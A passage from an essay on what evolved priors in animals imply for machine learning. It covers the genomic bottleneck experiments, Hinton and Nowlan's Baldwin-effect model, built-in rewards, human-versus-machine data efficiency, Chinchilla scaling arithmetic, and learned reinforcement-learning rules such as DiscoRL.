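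The calculation also leaves out the animal's environment. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* warns that genomic "encoding" is a metaphor, since a gene produces its usual result only in normal conditions. This makes the limit less severe than it looks, because genes needn't supply anything that the environment reliably provides. For example, a colt's genome doesn't have to specify the strength of gravity, because every colt feels it when first trying to stand.

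### Growing a large network from a small one

Simple rules can make grids and repeated circuits, but it isn't obvious that they could make a network for a task as specific as building a web. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. The "bottleneck" is co-author Zador's term for the genome's limited capacity to carry the brain's wiring from one generation to the next.

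The researchers used two networks, a large one that did the task and a small one that stood in for the genome. Every neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produced the whole large network, so the researchers had to keep only the small one.

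To train them for recognising handwritten digits, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated a cycle 500 times:

1. They trained the large network on 10,000 images.
2. They trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths.
3. They used the small network to generate a new large network, which started the next cycle.

A small network with 1,973 parameters generated the large network, which had 636,010. In a more extreme version, the small network had only 613. Anything the small network couldn't reproduce was lost at each cycle, so the large network gradually settled on solutions with a short description.

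| Task | Compression | Correct before any training | Correct for an ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections scores 10 per cent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections for the digit task, the network's score also fell to 10 per cent, so its ability depended on the pattern of connections and not just on their having about the right strengths.

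The method also worked for reinforcement learning. On the Atari game BeamRider, a network generated from 492 times fewer parameters played its first episode almost as well as a fully trained network. Performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run, the main experiments used only 4.9-fold compression.

These figures are far below the factor of 600,000 for the human brain. Larger networks may allow more compression, because the labels lengthen very slowly as the number of neurons grows. Ten bits can distinguish about 1,000 neurons, and 37 can distinguish 10¹¹. But the labels only identify neurons, and no experiment shows that a brain-sized network would still work if a genome-sized one generated it.

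The results on learning speed matter more for the argument about animals, and they are mixed. On the photographs, Shuvaev and colleagues were surprised to find that the generated network learned no faster than a random one, but started further along the same learning curve. An inherited ability of this kind saves an animal the time needed to acquire it, but doesn't make the animal a better learner.

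How quickly a network learned a new task depended on what it had inherited. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a random network, perhaps because it had to forget the digits first. A network generated for the photographs learned to recognise house numbers much faster, in one pass through the data instead of about 20. Copying all the trained connections directly saved the same amount of training, although the small network that generated the connections had 92 times fewer parameters. Passing on only the first two layers, which tend to pick up general features of images, worked better through the small network than by direct copying. Passing on only the last two made learning slower than starting from scratch.

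The simulated cheetahs showed a similar advantage. Many of the ordinary ones had learned to tumble or slide on their chins, which earned as much reward as running, while the compressed ones ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, all of them did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered faster because their gait still worked. The short description may have been too short to encode odd tricks that depended on exact conditions.

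So a bottleneck can favour general abilities that help with later learning, but it doesn't guarantee them. The experiment also differed from natural evolution in an important way, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge. They copied what each large network had learned back into its genome, which animals can't do. A mouse that learns to avoid traps doesn't pass that knowledge to its pups in their DNA. They argue that natural evolution can get a similar result more slowly through the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin.

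### How learning can guide evolution

In 1896, Baldwin wanted to explain how complicated instincts could evolve when half an instinct seemed useless. He proposed that an animal could learn the missing half. Animals that inherited more of the instinct would have less to learn and would do better, so the instinct could become complete over many generations without any animal passing on what it had learned.

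Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built a very simple model of this. Each individual has 20 genes, which control 20 possible connections in its brain. Only one arrangement of the connections is any use, and even a close match is worthless. A gene can be correct (1), wrong (0) or undecided (?). Where a gene is undecided, the individual learns the connection by guessing at random.

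Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the details. There are 1,000 individuals, and each gene starts as correct with a probability of 0.25, wrong with 0.25 and undecided with 0.5. Each individual gets up to 1,000 trials, setting all its undecided connections afresh each time, and it stops if it hits the right arrangement. If this happens on trial i, its fitness is

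F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to F. An individual that needs no trials has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. A child takes the first part of its genes from one parent and the remainder from the other. It inherits the question marks as question marks, whatever the parents guessed.

Without learning, every gene would be a one or a zero, and a random individual would have a 1 in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) chance of having all 20 right. Turney points out in *How to Shift Bias* that 50 generations of 1,000 individuals provide only 50,000 tries. Selection can't help until one does have all 20 right, because an individual with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none.

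With learning, an individual can succeed as long as it has no wrong genes, which has a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. About three of the first 1,000 individuals will qualify. A typical one has 13 undecided genes, so each trial has a 1 in 8,192 chance of success, and 1,000 trials give it about an 11 per cent chance. Some have fewer undecided genes and much better odds. Overall, the chance that at least one individual in the first generation succeeds is a little under half.

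Harvey calculated the average fitness of individuals with no wrong genes:

| Undecided genes (all others correct) | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 13 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20.0 |

Learning has turned a single spike of fitness into a hill. Replacing an undecided gene with a correct one now brings success sooner and so produces more offspring. Selection can therefore favour partial solutions, which would have given no advantage without learning. Only individuals without wrong genes benefit, because learning cannot correct a wrong gene, and a single one keeps fitness at 1 however many trials the individual gets.

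The genes of the first successful individuals spread quickly. In Harvey's runs, the first winner had typically supplied half or more of the population's genes within ten generations of appearing. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the wrong genes have disappeared by about the twentieth generation.

The undecided genes last much longer. An individual with five of them is almost as fit as one with none, because guessing five connections takes only about 32 trials, as the table shows. Hinton and Nowlan's graph shows about 45 per cent of genes still undecided after 50 generations. Harvey ran the model for 500 generations and found between 6 and 20 per cent still undecided. In 19 of his 20 runs, at least one gene had become undecided in the entire population. By then chance mattered more than selection. An animal shaped in this way would inherit most of a solution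 and the ability to learn the easy remainder.

Turney describes two phases of selection. The first favours learning, because it makes up for incomplete instincts, and the second favours instinct, because learning takes time and involves mistakes. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, the second phase stalls because these disadvantages become so small. If one wrong guess could be fatal, as it might be for a young animal learning about cliffs, we would expect evolution to complete the instinct.

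Learning in the model, which is often cited for how much work learning saves, reduces the number of animals needed rather than the number of trials. In an early generation, 1,000 individuals make nearly 1,000 trials each, or about a million in total, which is about the number of possible arrangements. A computer could have checked every arrangement once in about as many trials. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a trial takes an animal much less time and energy than producing another animal, which is true in nature. A developer who simulates evolution has to spend computing time on the trials as well.

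They also overstated how badly evolution does without learning. They wrote that a correct individual would leave fewer than one correct descendant on average, because mating would break up its genes, so the solution could never spread. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari redid the calculation in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014). A correct individual with a random mate has a correct child about one time in 19, and its fitness of 20 gives it about 20 matings, so it leaves 20/19, or about 1.05, correct offspring. That is just enough for the solution to spread. In 100 runs of the model without learning, the correct genes took over the whole population within 150 generations 14 times.

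Processes other than learning can also reward a partial solution. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation by putting individuals into groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member had the correct gene. The average number of correct genes rose rapidly from 6 to 16.

Santos and colleagues say there is no clear evidence that the Baldwin effect has occurred in nature. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that the effect matters only if evolution faces problems that would otherwise have no gradual route to the solution, and admitted that nobody knew how common such problems were. Their model shows that learned abilities could become innate without being copied into the genes, but not that spiders came to build webs this way.

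Hinton and Nowlan's model assumes that an individual can recognise success, since it stops guessing when it finds the right arrangement. They mention in a footnote that this ability has to exist before learning can guide evolution. A learner in nature would need some inherited way of telling that things are going well, such as no longer feeling hungry.

### The case for built-in rewards

Some researchers think inherited rewards matter more than anything else on the list. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain, so evolution probably supplied good hyperparameters and loss functions, and the brain learns the rest during life. Hyperparameters are settings such as the size of a network and how fast it changes. A loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and it works much like a reward. The essay reports that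 the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers the loss functions more important than the hyperparameters.

Steven Byrnes, who argued with Ngo about GPT-3, has developed a detailed version of this idea. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and starts life without useful knowledge, and a much smaller steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part's circuits are largely innate and produce drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. On this view, people learn most of what they know, but evolution determines what they want to learn about.

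Genes can't specify which neurons will come to represent things an animal has yet to learn about, such as a friend's approval or an unpaid bill. Byrnes proposes that the innate circuits train the learned ones. Suppose the brainstem triggers alarm in response to small, scuttling shapes. The learning part of the brain comes to predict when that alarm will occur, using everything the brain has learned. Later, hearing "there's a spider on your shoulder" is enough to cause alarm, although the genome encodes nothing about English. In this way, a crude detector that takes little DNA to specify can come to apply to many situations.

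This fits the capacity limit well and suggests another way to interpret Zador's deer mice example. The foster experiment shows that the difference between the two species' burrows is inherited, but not what each species inherits. The species that digs long tunnels might inherit the digging movements, or it might find a short tunnel unsatisfactory and keep digging.

But a reward alone doesn't make learning fast. DQN had a clear reward and still needed 926 hours of practice at each game. A colt that inherited only a desire to stand would fall over for much longer than real colts do, so it must also inherit a good deal of neural wiring for controlling its legs. Byrnes's account is more convincing for what people learn over years than for what a colt does within hours of birth.

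Ilya Sutskever uses a medical case to argue that inherited values matter. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, about a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage, perhaps from a stroke or an accident. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he became extremely bad at decisions, taking hours to choose his socks and making terrible financial choices. Sutskever suggests that emotions work as part of a value function, indicating during a task how well things are going, and that evolution hard-coded something important about them.

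He also thinks emotions are fairly simple compared with what people learn, and that this makes them useful in a world so different from the one they evolved in. Fear and affection still work in a city, where a complicated instinct about a particular landscape would be useless. Emotions can still fail, and his example is hunger, which guides people badly when food is always available.

### The patient who could not decide

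Sutskever doesn't name the patient, but the closest well-known match is EVR, a man whom the neuropsychologist Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Damasio later wrote about him as "Elliot". A brain tumour and the operation to remove it had damaged the lower and middle parts of both his frontal lobes. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he couldn't keep a job, lost his savings in a foolish business venture, and could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing restaurants' menus, seating and atmosphere.

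Damasio and his colleagues found that patients with this kind of damage showed unusually weak bodily reactions to disturbing pictures. He proposed that feelings normally mark some options as good or bad before we begin to reason about them. On this account, a person without such feelings would consider every restaurant equally and never finish deliberating. Feelings in this role are close to what Sutskever means by a value function, and the case is good evidence that someone can reason well on tests and still be unable to run his own life.

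The case is weaker evidence that emotion was what the patient lacked. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether he really lost all emotion, and whether the injury might also have damaged his thinking. Both doubts have support. People with similar injuries can be irritable, and in one bargaining experiment they rejected unfair offers more often than other people, which suggests they still had some feelings. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found in 2005 that such patients did as well as healthy people on Damasio's best-known gambling test once the cards were rearranged so that nobody had to unlearn a first impression. Their trouble on the original test may therefore have been in changing their minds.

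The case provides even less evidence about what evolution supplied. EVR was an adult when he became ill, so the damage could have destroyed values he had learned over 35 years as easily as anything innate. The damage was in the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the learning part of the brain, and not in the hypothalamus or brainstem, where he locates the built-in rewards. On Byrnes's account, then, EVR probably kept his innate rewards and lost some of the learned connections between those rewards and choices such as where to eat.

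Injuries in infancy are more informative, because they come before most learning. In 1999 Damasio's group described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Like EVR, they had normal intelligence and made disastrous decisions. Unlike him, they had never properly learned the social and moral rules that patients injured as adults can still explain. This suggests that a child needs the connection between feelings and choices to learn such rules, as we would expect if inherited rewards train the rest of the brain. But the evidence comes from only two people, and they had lost the connection rather than the rewards themselves.

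## What evolved priors imply for reinforcement learning

The premise that evolution supplied animals' priors is largely right, but what it implies for machines is less obvious. A colt may learn to walk quickly because it is born with most of what it needs, or because it learns more from each stumble. A developer trying to match it would need a quite different approach in each case.

### The size of the gap

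*The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to 210 million words, which is close to Patel's figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood. A training set of 10 trillion tokens contains about 50,000 times as much language, and one of 200 trillion contains a million times as much.

But the model also ends up knowing far more than a person does. Few 18-year-olds can both summarise Hungarian tax law and debug a Fortran program, so some of the extra data gives the model breadth that people never acquire. Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but somehow knows it more deeply, and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. Nobody knows how much of the data produces this breadth and how much is needed only because the model learns inefficiently.

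Driving is a better comparison because the skill is the same for both, but the usual figures for human practice look low. Patel gives a teenager 20 hours, and Sutskever, repeating a point he attributes to Yann LeCun, gives ten. California requires 50 hours of supervised practice for learners under 18, and the British driving agency's usual estimate is about 45 hours of lessons plus 22 of private practice.

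Patel also claims that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life. That ratio is about right if simulated miles count. The teenager has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Around 2021, Waymo reported some 20 million miles of autonomous driving on public roads, which is roughly 800,000 hours at 25 miles an hour, or only nine times as much. It also reported tens of billions of simulated miles, and 20 billion at the same speed would be almost 9,000 times as much. Compared with 50 hours of practice alone, the road miles are 16,000 times as much and the simulated miles are 16 million times as much.

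Not all of those miles were training data, and Waymo needed its cars to drive much more safely than a new teenage driver does. The machines clearly needed more experience than a teenager, but that could mean anywhere from about ten times to more than ten million times as much, depending on what counts as experience.

### Three explanations

One explanation for the gap is inherited content, such as wiring for seeing and moving. If this explains most of the gap, people should be far better than machines at ancient skills but have little advantage at tasks their ancestors never did. People should also learn a new task far more slowly when it is made to look unlike anything familiar.

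Another possible explanation is that people have a better learning method. Their advantage should then extend to skills too recent for evolution to have shaped, and a machine with the same method would need less data for everything. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* supports this view. It attributes people's rapid learning partly to "meta-control", a process that chooses between the brain's learning systems according to how uncertain each one's estimates are. Meta-control also determines when to learn gradually and when to draw a conclusion from a few observations. The best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time lacked these abilities.

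Alternatively, people may get more data than a word count suggests, because they also take it in through their eyes, ears and skin. If so, people who lack a major sense should learn less, and machines trained on video should catch up with people.

All three could be partly true, but they leave out childhood learning, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Much of what an adult brings to a new task is knowledge learned in childhood, which evolution didn't supply, at least not directly.

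### Skills too new to have evolved

Sutskever tries to separate inherited knowledge from the ability to learn by asking how old a skill is. He thinks evolution prepared people well for vision, hearing and movement. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Mathematics and programming, however, are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. He argues that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, people may have "just better machine learning, period".

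He puts language in the same group, which is the weakest part of his argument. People have been talking for at least tens of thousands of years, and many linguists think children inherit something specific to language.

Patel's version concerns what happens after pretraining. If the trillions of tokens only give a model what evolution gave humans, a pretrained model should learn its next skill about as easily as an educated person does. But developers hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model may also attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times, where a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

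This is good evidence that inherited content isn't the whole explanation, but new skills can still draw on old abilities. Mathematics uses a sense of quantity and space that is much older than algebra. People also designed mathematics and programming languages for other people to learn, and notations that nobody could master didn't last. A student who starts programming at 18 has already had a dozen years of schooling. Sutskever also mentions that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case copying the human method might take a lot of computation.

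The comparison also leaves out in-context learning, in which a model learns from material in its context without any change to its parameters. When Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, Patel calculated how much information Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stores per token. Its parameters hold about 0.07 bits for each training token, while its working memory holds 320 kilobytes for each token in the current conversation, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not understanding, but they fit Karpathy's observation that a model is vague about a book from its training data and much better when given the chapter.

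In-context learning can be very fast. GPT-6 Astra worked out most of the unfamiliar ARC games in fewer actions than the median human tester. But whatever a model learns this way disappears with the context unless something saves it, while a person who learns a programming language still knows it next month. So the recent-skills argument is much stronger as a claim about lasting learning than as a claim that machines can't learn anything new from a few examples.

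### Counting what the senses take in

Patel estimates that a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Counting it along with language shrinks the gap to about a thousandfold. He argues that this sensory data can't be very important, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no source for either claim.

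Blind people show that general intelligence doesn't require sight. But they still hear, touch things and move around, and deaf people still see. These cases show that people can do without one sense, but they leave open how much people gain from the others.

The claim about deaf people's language is more doubtful. Signed languages convey ideas at about the same rate as speech, so a deaf child of fluent signers may get roughly as much language as a hearing child. Deaf children whose families don't sign often get much less in their first years, and many have lasting difficulties with language. Patel's argument requires the opposite, although these difficulties may come more from limited early exposure than from a smaller total quantity of language.

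The size of the sensory gap also depends heavily on how one counts. In 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, two eyes would deliver nearly 1,000 terabytes over 18 years of waking life. A hundred trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, is 400 terabytes. By this measure the person has received more data than the model, though most of the person's data is repetitive.

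Self-driving cars offer a better test. They have several cameras, and Waymo's cars had recorded far more hours of road than any teenager has seen. If machines mainly lacked raw sensory data, they should have caught up with humans at driving before other skills.

### A video game without familiar cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured what happens when people can't use their priors. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. Then they redrew it to hide particular kinds of information, without changing the layout or the shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version. The players knew they had to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys, but they weren't told the goal.

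| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textured background that disguises platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for dangerous things | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders, no two of them alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
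| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for mattered less than knowing that a distinct object was there and worth visiting. With all the visual cues gone, people wandered almost at random and visited nine times as many different game states as in the original game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes probably overstates human ability, since the people who quit never finished and nobody could play for more than half an hour.

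The full game was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time, so people and a machine were compared on a smaller one. Forty people finished it in about a minute, with 3,000 key inputs. Another 40 needed 6,500 to finish a version without recognisable objects. An agent trained from scratch, with a bonus for exploring, took about 4 million inputs on each version.

People therefore went from about 1,300 times as efficient as the machine to about 600 times. On these numbers most of the gap remained, although researchers often cite the experiment as evidence of how much priors matter. Hiding all the visual cues made players take eleven times as long in the larger game. If it had the same effect in the smaller game, they would need about 33,000 inputs, still 120 times fewer than the agent.

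We can't credit all of the remainder to a better learning method. The players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves you left and that games have goals. Turning gravity sideways or reversing the keys raised the average time in the original game to about three minutes. When Dubey and colleagues combined hidden visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys in one version, they struggled to finish it themselves, despite hundreds of attempts at an earlier version. The agent also dates from 2017, before EfficientZero and BBF cut the experience needed to learn Atari games.

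We can't tell from the experiment which of the players' priors were inherited, though the knowledge that keys open doors was certainly learned. Dubey and colleagues compare their results with studies of infants. Babies have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. They can't quickly recognise individual objects, or tell a safe step from a cliff, until about 18 months or later. Players did worst without the priors that develop earliest. This is what we would expect if the most general priors are inherited and the details are learned, though a baby can also learn a good deal in two months.

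The agent also had one prior. It did about equally well on every version of the game except the one where similar things no longer looked alike, where it needed nearly twice as many inputs. The agent processed the game's images with a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the image. This amounts to assuming that things that look alike should be treated alike. Engineers could describe this useful prior briefly enough to build it in, so it needed no training data.

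Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models learn more from the same data, and the human brain is still larger than any of them by one common measure. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses, compared with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. So perhaps a model the size of a brain would learn as efficiently as a person.

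DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) provides a way to estimate this. It fitted a formula, named after the paper's model Chinchilla, to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third from having too little data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives A ≈ 406.4 and B ≈ 410.7.

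Start with a compute-optimal model, meaning one that reaches the lowest loss available for its training budget. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget, doubling the model halves the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best balance by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, which gives

0.34 × A/N^0.34 = 0.28 × B/D^0.28

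The parameter term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82 times, the data term, and the two together equal 1.82 × B/D^0.28. Now give the model unlimited parameters. The parameter term vanishes, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss gets any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough, then

B/D′^0.28 = 1.82 × B/D^0.28

D/D′ = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

So even an infinitely large model would need only 8.5 times less data. A, B and E cancel out, so this factor depends only on the exponents. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different body of text and got about 0.353 for both exponents, which makes the factor 7. With the original exponents, a model 20 times larger, about the size of a brain on Patel's figures, would need 4.5 times less data.

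Many developers train smaller models on more data than is optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Such models have more to gain from extra parameters. For the Llama 3 model in Patel's calculation, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a factor of about 12. All of these numbers are far below 50,000. If the two exponents were equal, each would have to be about 0.064 to produce a saving that large, which is less than a fifth of the value in the 2023 fit.

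This is not conclusive. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula was not very good at predicting the loss of larger runs from smaller ones. Its predictions got worse as the difference in computation grew, and an infinitely large model is the most extreme extrapolation possible. The formula also treats every token as new, but a learner can reuse data, as BBF did with its Atari frames.

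A more basic problem is that the calculation holds the loss constant. A model lowers its loss partly by learning obscure facts and the habits of thousands of writers, which a person never does. Nobody reaches a leading model's loss after 200 million words, so we can't use the formula to estimate how much data a model would need to understand a few subjects as well as a person does.

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. That seems right, but it isn't evidence that people have a better learning method rather than inherited content. The formula describes networks that start from random parameters and learn in one particular way, and changing either the starting parameters or the learning method could produce a different curve.

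### Whether pretraining is more like evolution or childhood

How unfavourable the comparison looks also depends on which part of an animal's history corresponds to a machine's training.

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, and he thinks evolution built that in. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate documents from the internet, which gives the models a starting point with a lot of knowledge and some intelligence. Like Yao, he thinks OpenAI's early work on agents, some of which he did himself, came too soon because this starting point didn't exist yet.

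Patel objected that evolution, limited by the size of the genome, seems to have found an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed, but replied that pretraining both fills the network with facts and develops the internal machinery for in-context learning and problem-solving. He suspects that the facts get in the way, and would like to remove most of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". This is a good answer to Patel, because in-context learning is an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, and pretraining produced it without anyone designing it. But nobody has yet shown how to keep the core without the facts, or how much less data would be needed to produce the core alone.

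Steven Byrnes thinks childhood is a better comparison for training than evolution is. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he likens the genome to the code that engineers write, and training to what a brain learns during life. In this analogy, engineers do evolution's job. They developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics and trying things out, rather than by breeding them over many generations. He argues that automated search is best for finding algorithms that are complicated but need little computation to run, such as one that recognises trucks. It suits learning algorithms less well, because they rest on a few simple principles and testing one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

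Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden leap in AI abilities.) He points out that evolution loses nearly everything that individual learners learn. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, and death erases the results. Evolution then makes one small change to the design and starts again with a new learner, whereas AI developers put most of the computation into a single learner and keep it.

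Human culture avoids some of this waste. By Pope's rough calculation, even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. He attributes the breadth of human ability to this growing stock of training data rather than to a small change in the brain. If he is right, people seem to learn efficiently partly because their lessons are good. A child who learns arithmetic in a few years benefits from centuries of work on how to write numbers down.

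Byrnes and Pope compare a training run to a childhood, which makes machines look very inefficient because a childhood involves so much less data. But a training run usually starts from random parameters, while a child starts with inherited wiring and rewards. Byrnes counts these as part of the code, though nobody has written code that makes a robot as capable as a newborn zebra. Until somebody does, developers have to get the same abilities from data, and that part of training replaces evolution's work. Sutskever's position seems the most reasonable. He thinks pretraining is an attempt to fill the roles of both evolution and childhood, and doesn't match either very closely.

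Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, rejects imitation as a starting point. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen if it acts. He denies that imitation gives the model a useful prior, because a prior is an initial belief about what is true and must be checkable, and without a goal nothing the model says is right or wrong. He says that animals learn by trying things and predicting what comes next, and that squirrels do this without any schooling. In his view, understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

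Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely. Each generation has to copy its elders before it can improve on them. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to the learning that people share with other animals.

Karpathy's more damaging answer to the squirrel example is that a squirrel does not learn everything from experience, because it inherits a brain that evolution has already shaped. He also doubts that people use reinforcement learning much outside motor skills. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, saying that assuming they do helps him predict both other people and himself. Developers have partly met Sutton's demand for something to check against. Reinforcement learning gives a pretrained model a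 goal, such as passing a program's tests, and what the model has learned from imitation lets it reach that goal often enough to learn from the reward.

Sutton replies that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. He also expects systems that learn from experience to eventually beat those built on human knowledge, as he thinks they always have. He may well be right about which method wins in the end, but that gives little reason to expect agents trained from scratch to arrive first. He has since founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

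### Learning rules found by machine

Byrnes wrote that people, not automated search, had invented every well-known learning algorithm. That is no longer true of reinforcement learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an early exception, a learning rule that a computer found by searching only in toy environments. The rule also worked, to a modest degree, on Atari games. The search had found its own version of bootstrapping, the technique DQN used to adjust each prediction towards a later one.

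DeepMind's DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*, took this much further. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the equations that determine how an agent changes after each experience. DiscoRL replaces these equations with a second neural network, the meta-network, which uses the agent's predictions and rewards to determine the loss that the agent should reduce. The agent also makes extra predictions with no assigned meaning, so that the search can find a use for them.

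The meta-network begins with random parameters, so its first rule is random too. Many agents learn by this rule, each in its own environment. The researchers then measure the agents' performance, calculate which small change to the meta-network would have improved it, and apply that change. After many repetitions, agents using the rule learn faster and more effectively. The extra predictions came to indicate large rewards in the near future, among other things, much as a value function would.

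Oh and colleagues found one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They used it unchanged to train new agents on the ProcGen games and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both collections to the Atari games to find a second rule, Disco103, and tested the two rules on three games that neither search had used: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that the rules beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, including some with screens and controls very different from those in the search. The rules also improved as the search used more environments and more varied ones.

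DiscoRL is the closest machine counterpart to evolution finding a learning method. The new agents received a learning rule but no knowledge of the games. This is also evidence against Byrnes's view that learning algorithms are a bad fit for automated design, although people still designed the agents' networks and the search. But doing as well as the best human-designed algorithms is still far short of learning to drive in 50 hours. The search also used only games and simulated tasks, so DiscoRL needed a supply of environments to train in, just as the agents did.

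Earlier searches for networks that learn quickly sometimes found networks that already had useful features, rather than a better way of learning. Pope describes Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which trains a network so that a few steps of further learning will adapt it to a new task. The original version used 10 to 40 times as much computation on those inner steps as on the outer search for a good starting network. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner learning and got about the same performance, apparently because the network's features already suited the new tasks. The same could be true of people, and it would be hard to tell from the outside whether someone learned quickly because of what they started with or because of how they learn.

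### What developers would have to supply

If people learn quickly mainly because of rich inherited content, developers have to replace that content with data. How hard this is depends on what people have recorded. They have written a lot about contracts, for example, but very little about how hard to grip an egg. For skills like gripping an egg, an agent would need demonstrations or a great deal of practice, and the fact that learning from interaction is slow would remain a serious obstacle. However, each ability would have to be learned only once, because developers can copy a trained network.

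If people have a better learning method, the data requirement comes from today's algorithms. Finding that method could take decades, but once it was found, the need for data would fall in every field at once, including those where nobody can build a good simulator. Sutskever takes human learning as proof that such a method exists. He says he has opinions about the principle behind it, but that circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail.

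The evidence suggests that evolution gave humans built-in knowledge for seeing and moving, and a better way of learning for lasting skills such as programming, though learning in childhood makes both conclusions less certain. The distinction between knowledge and learning method would matter most where experience is slow to arrive. At six months per attempt, an agent that could learn to found companies from three attempts instead of a hundred would need eighteen months rather than fifty years.

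## Training agents to deal with people

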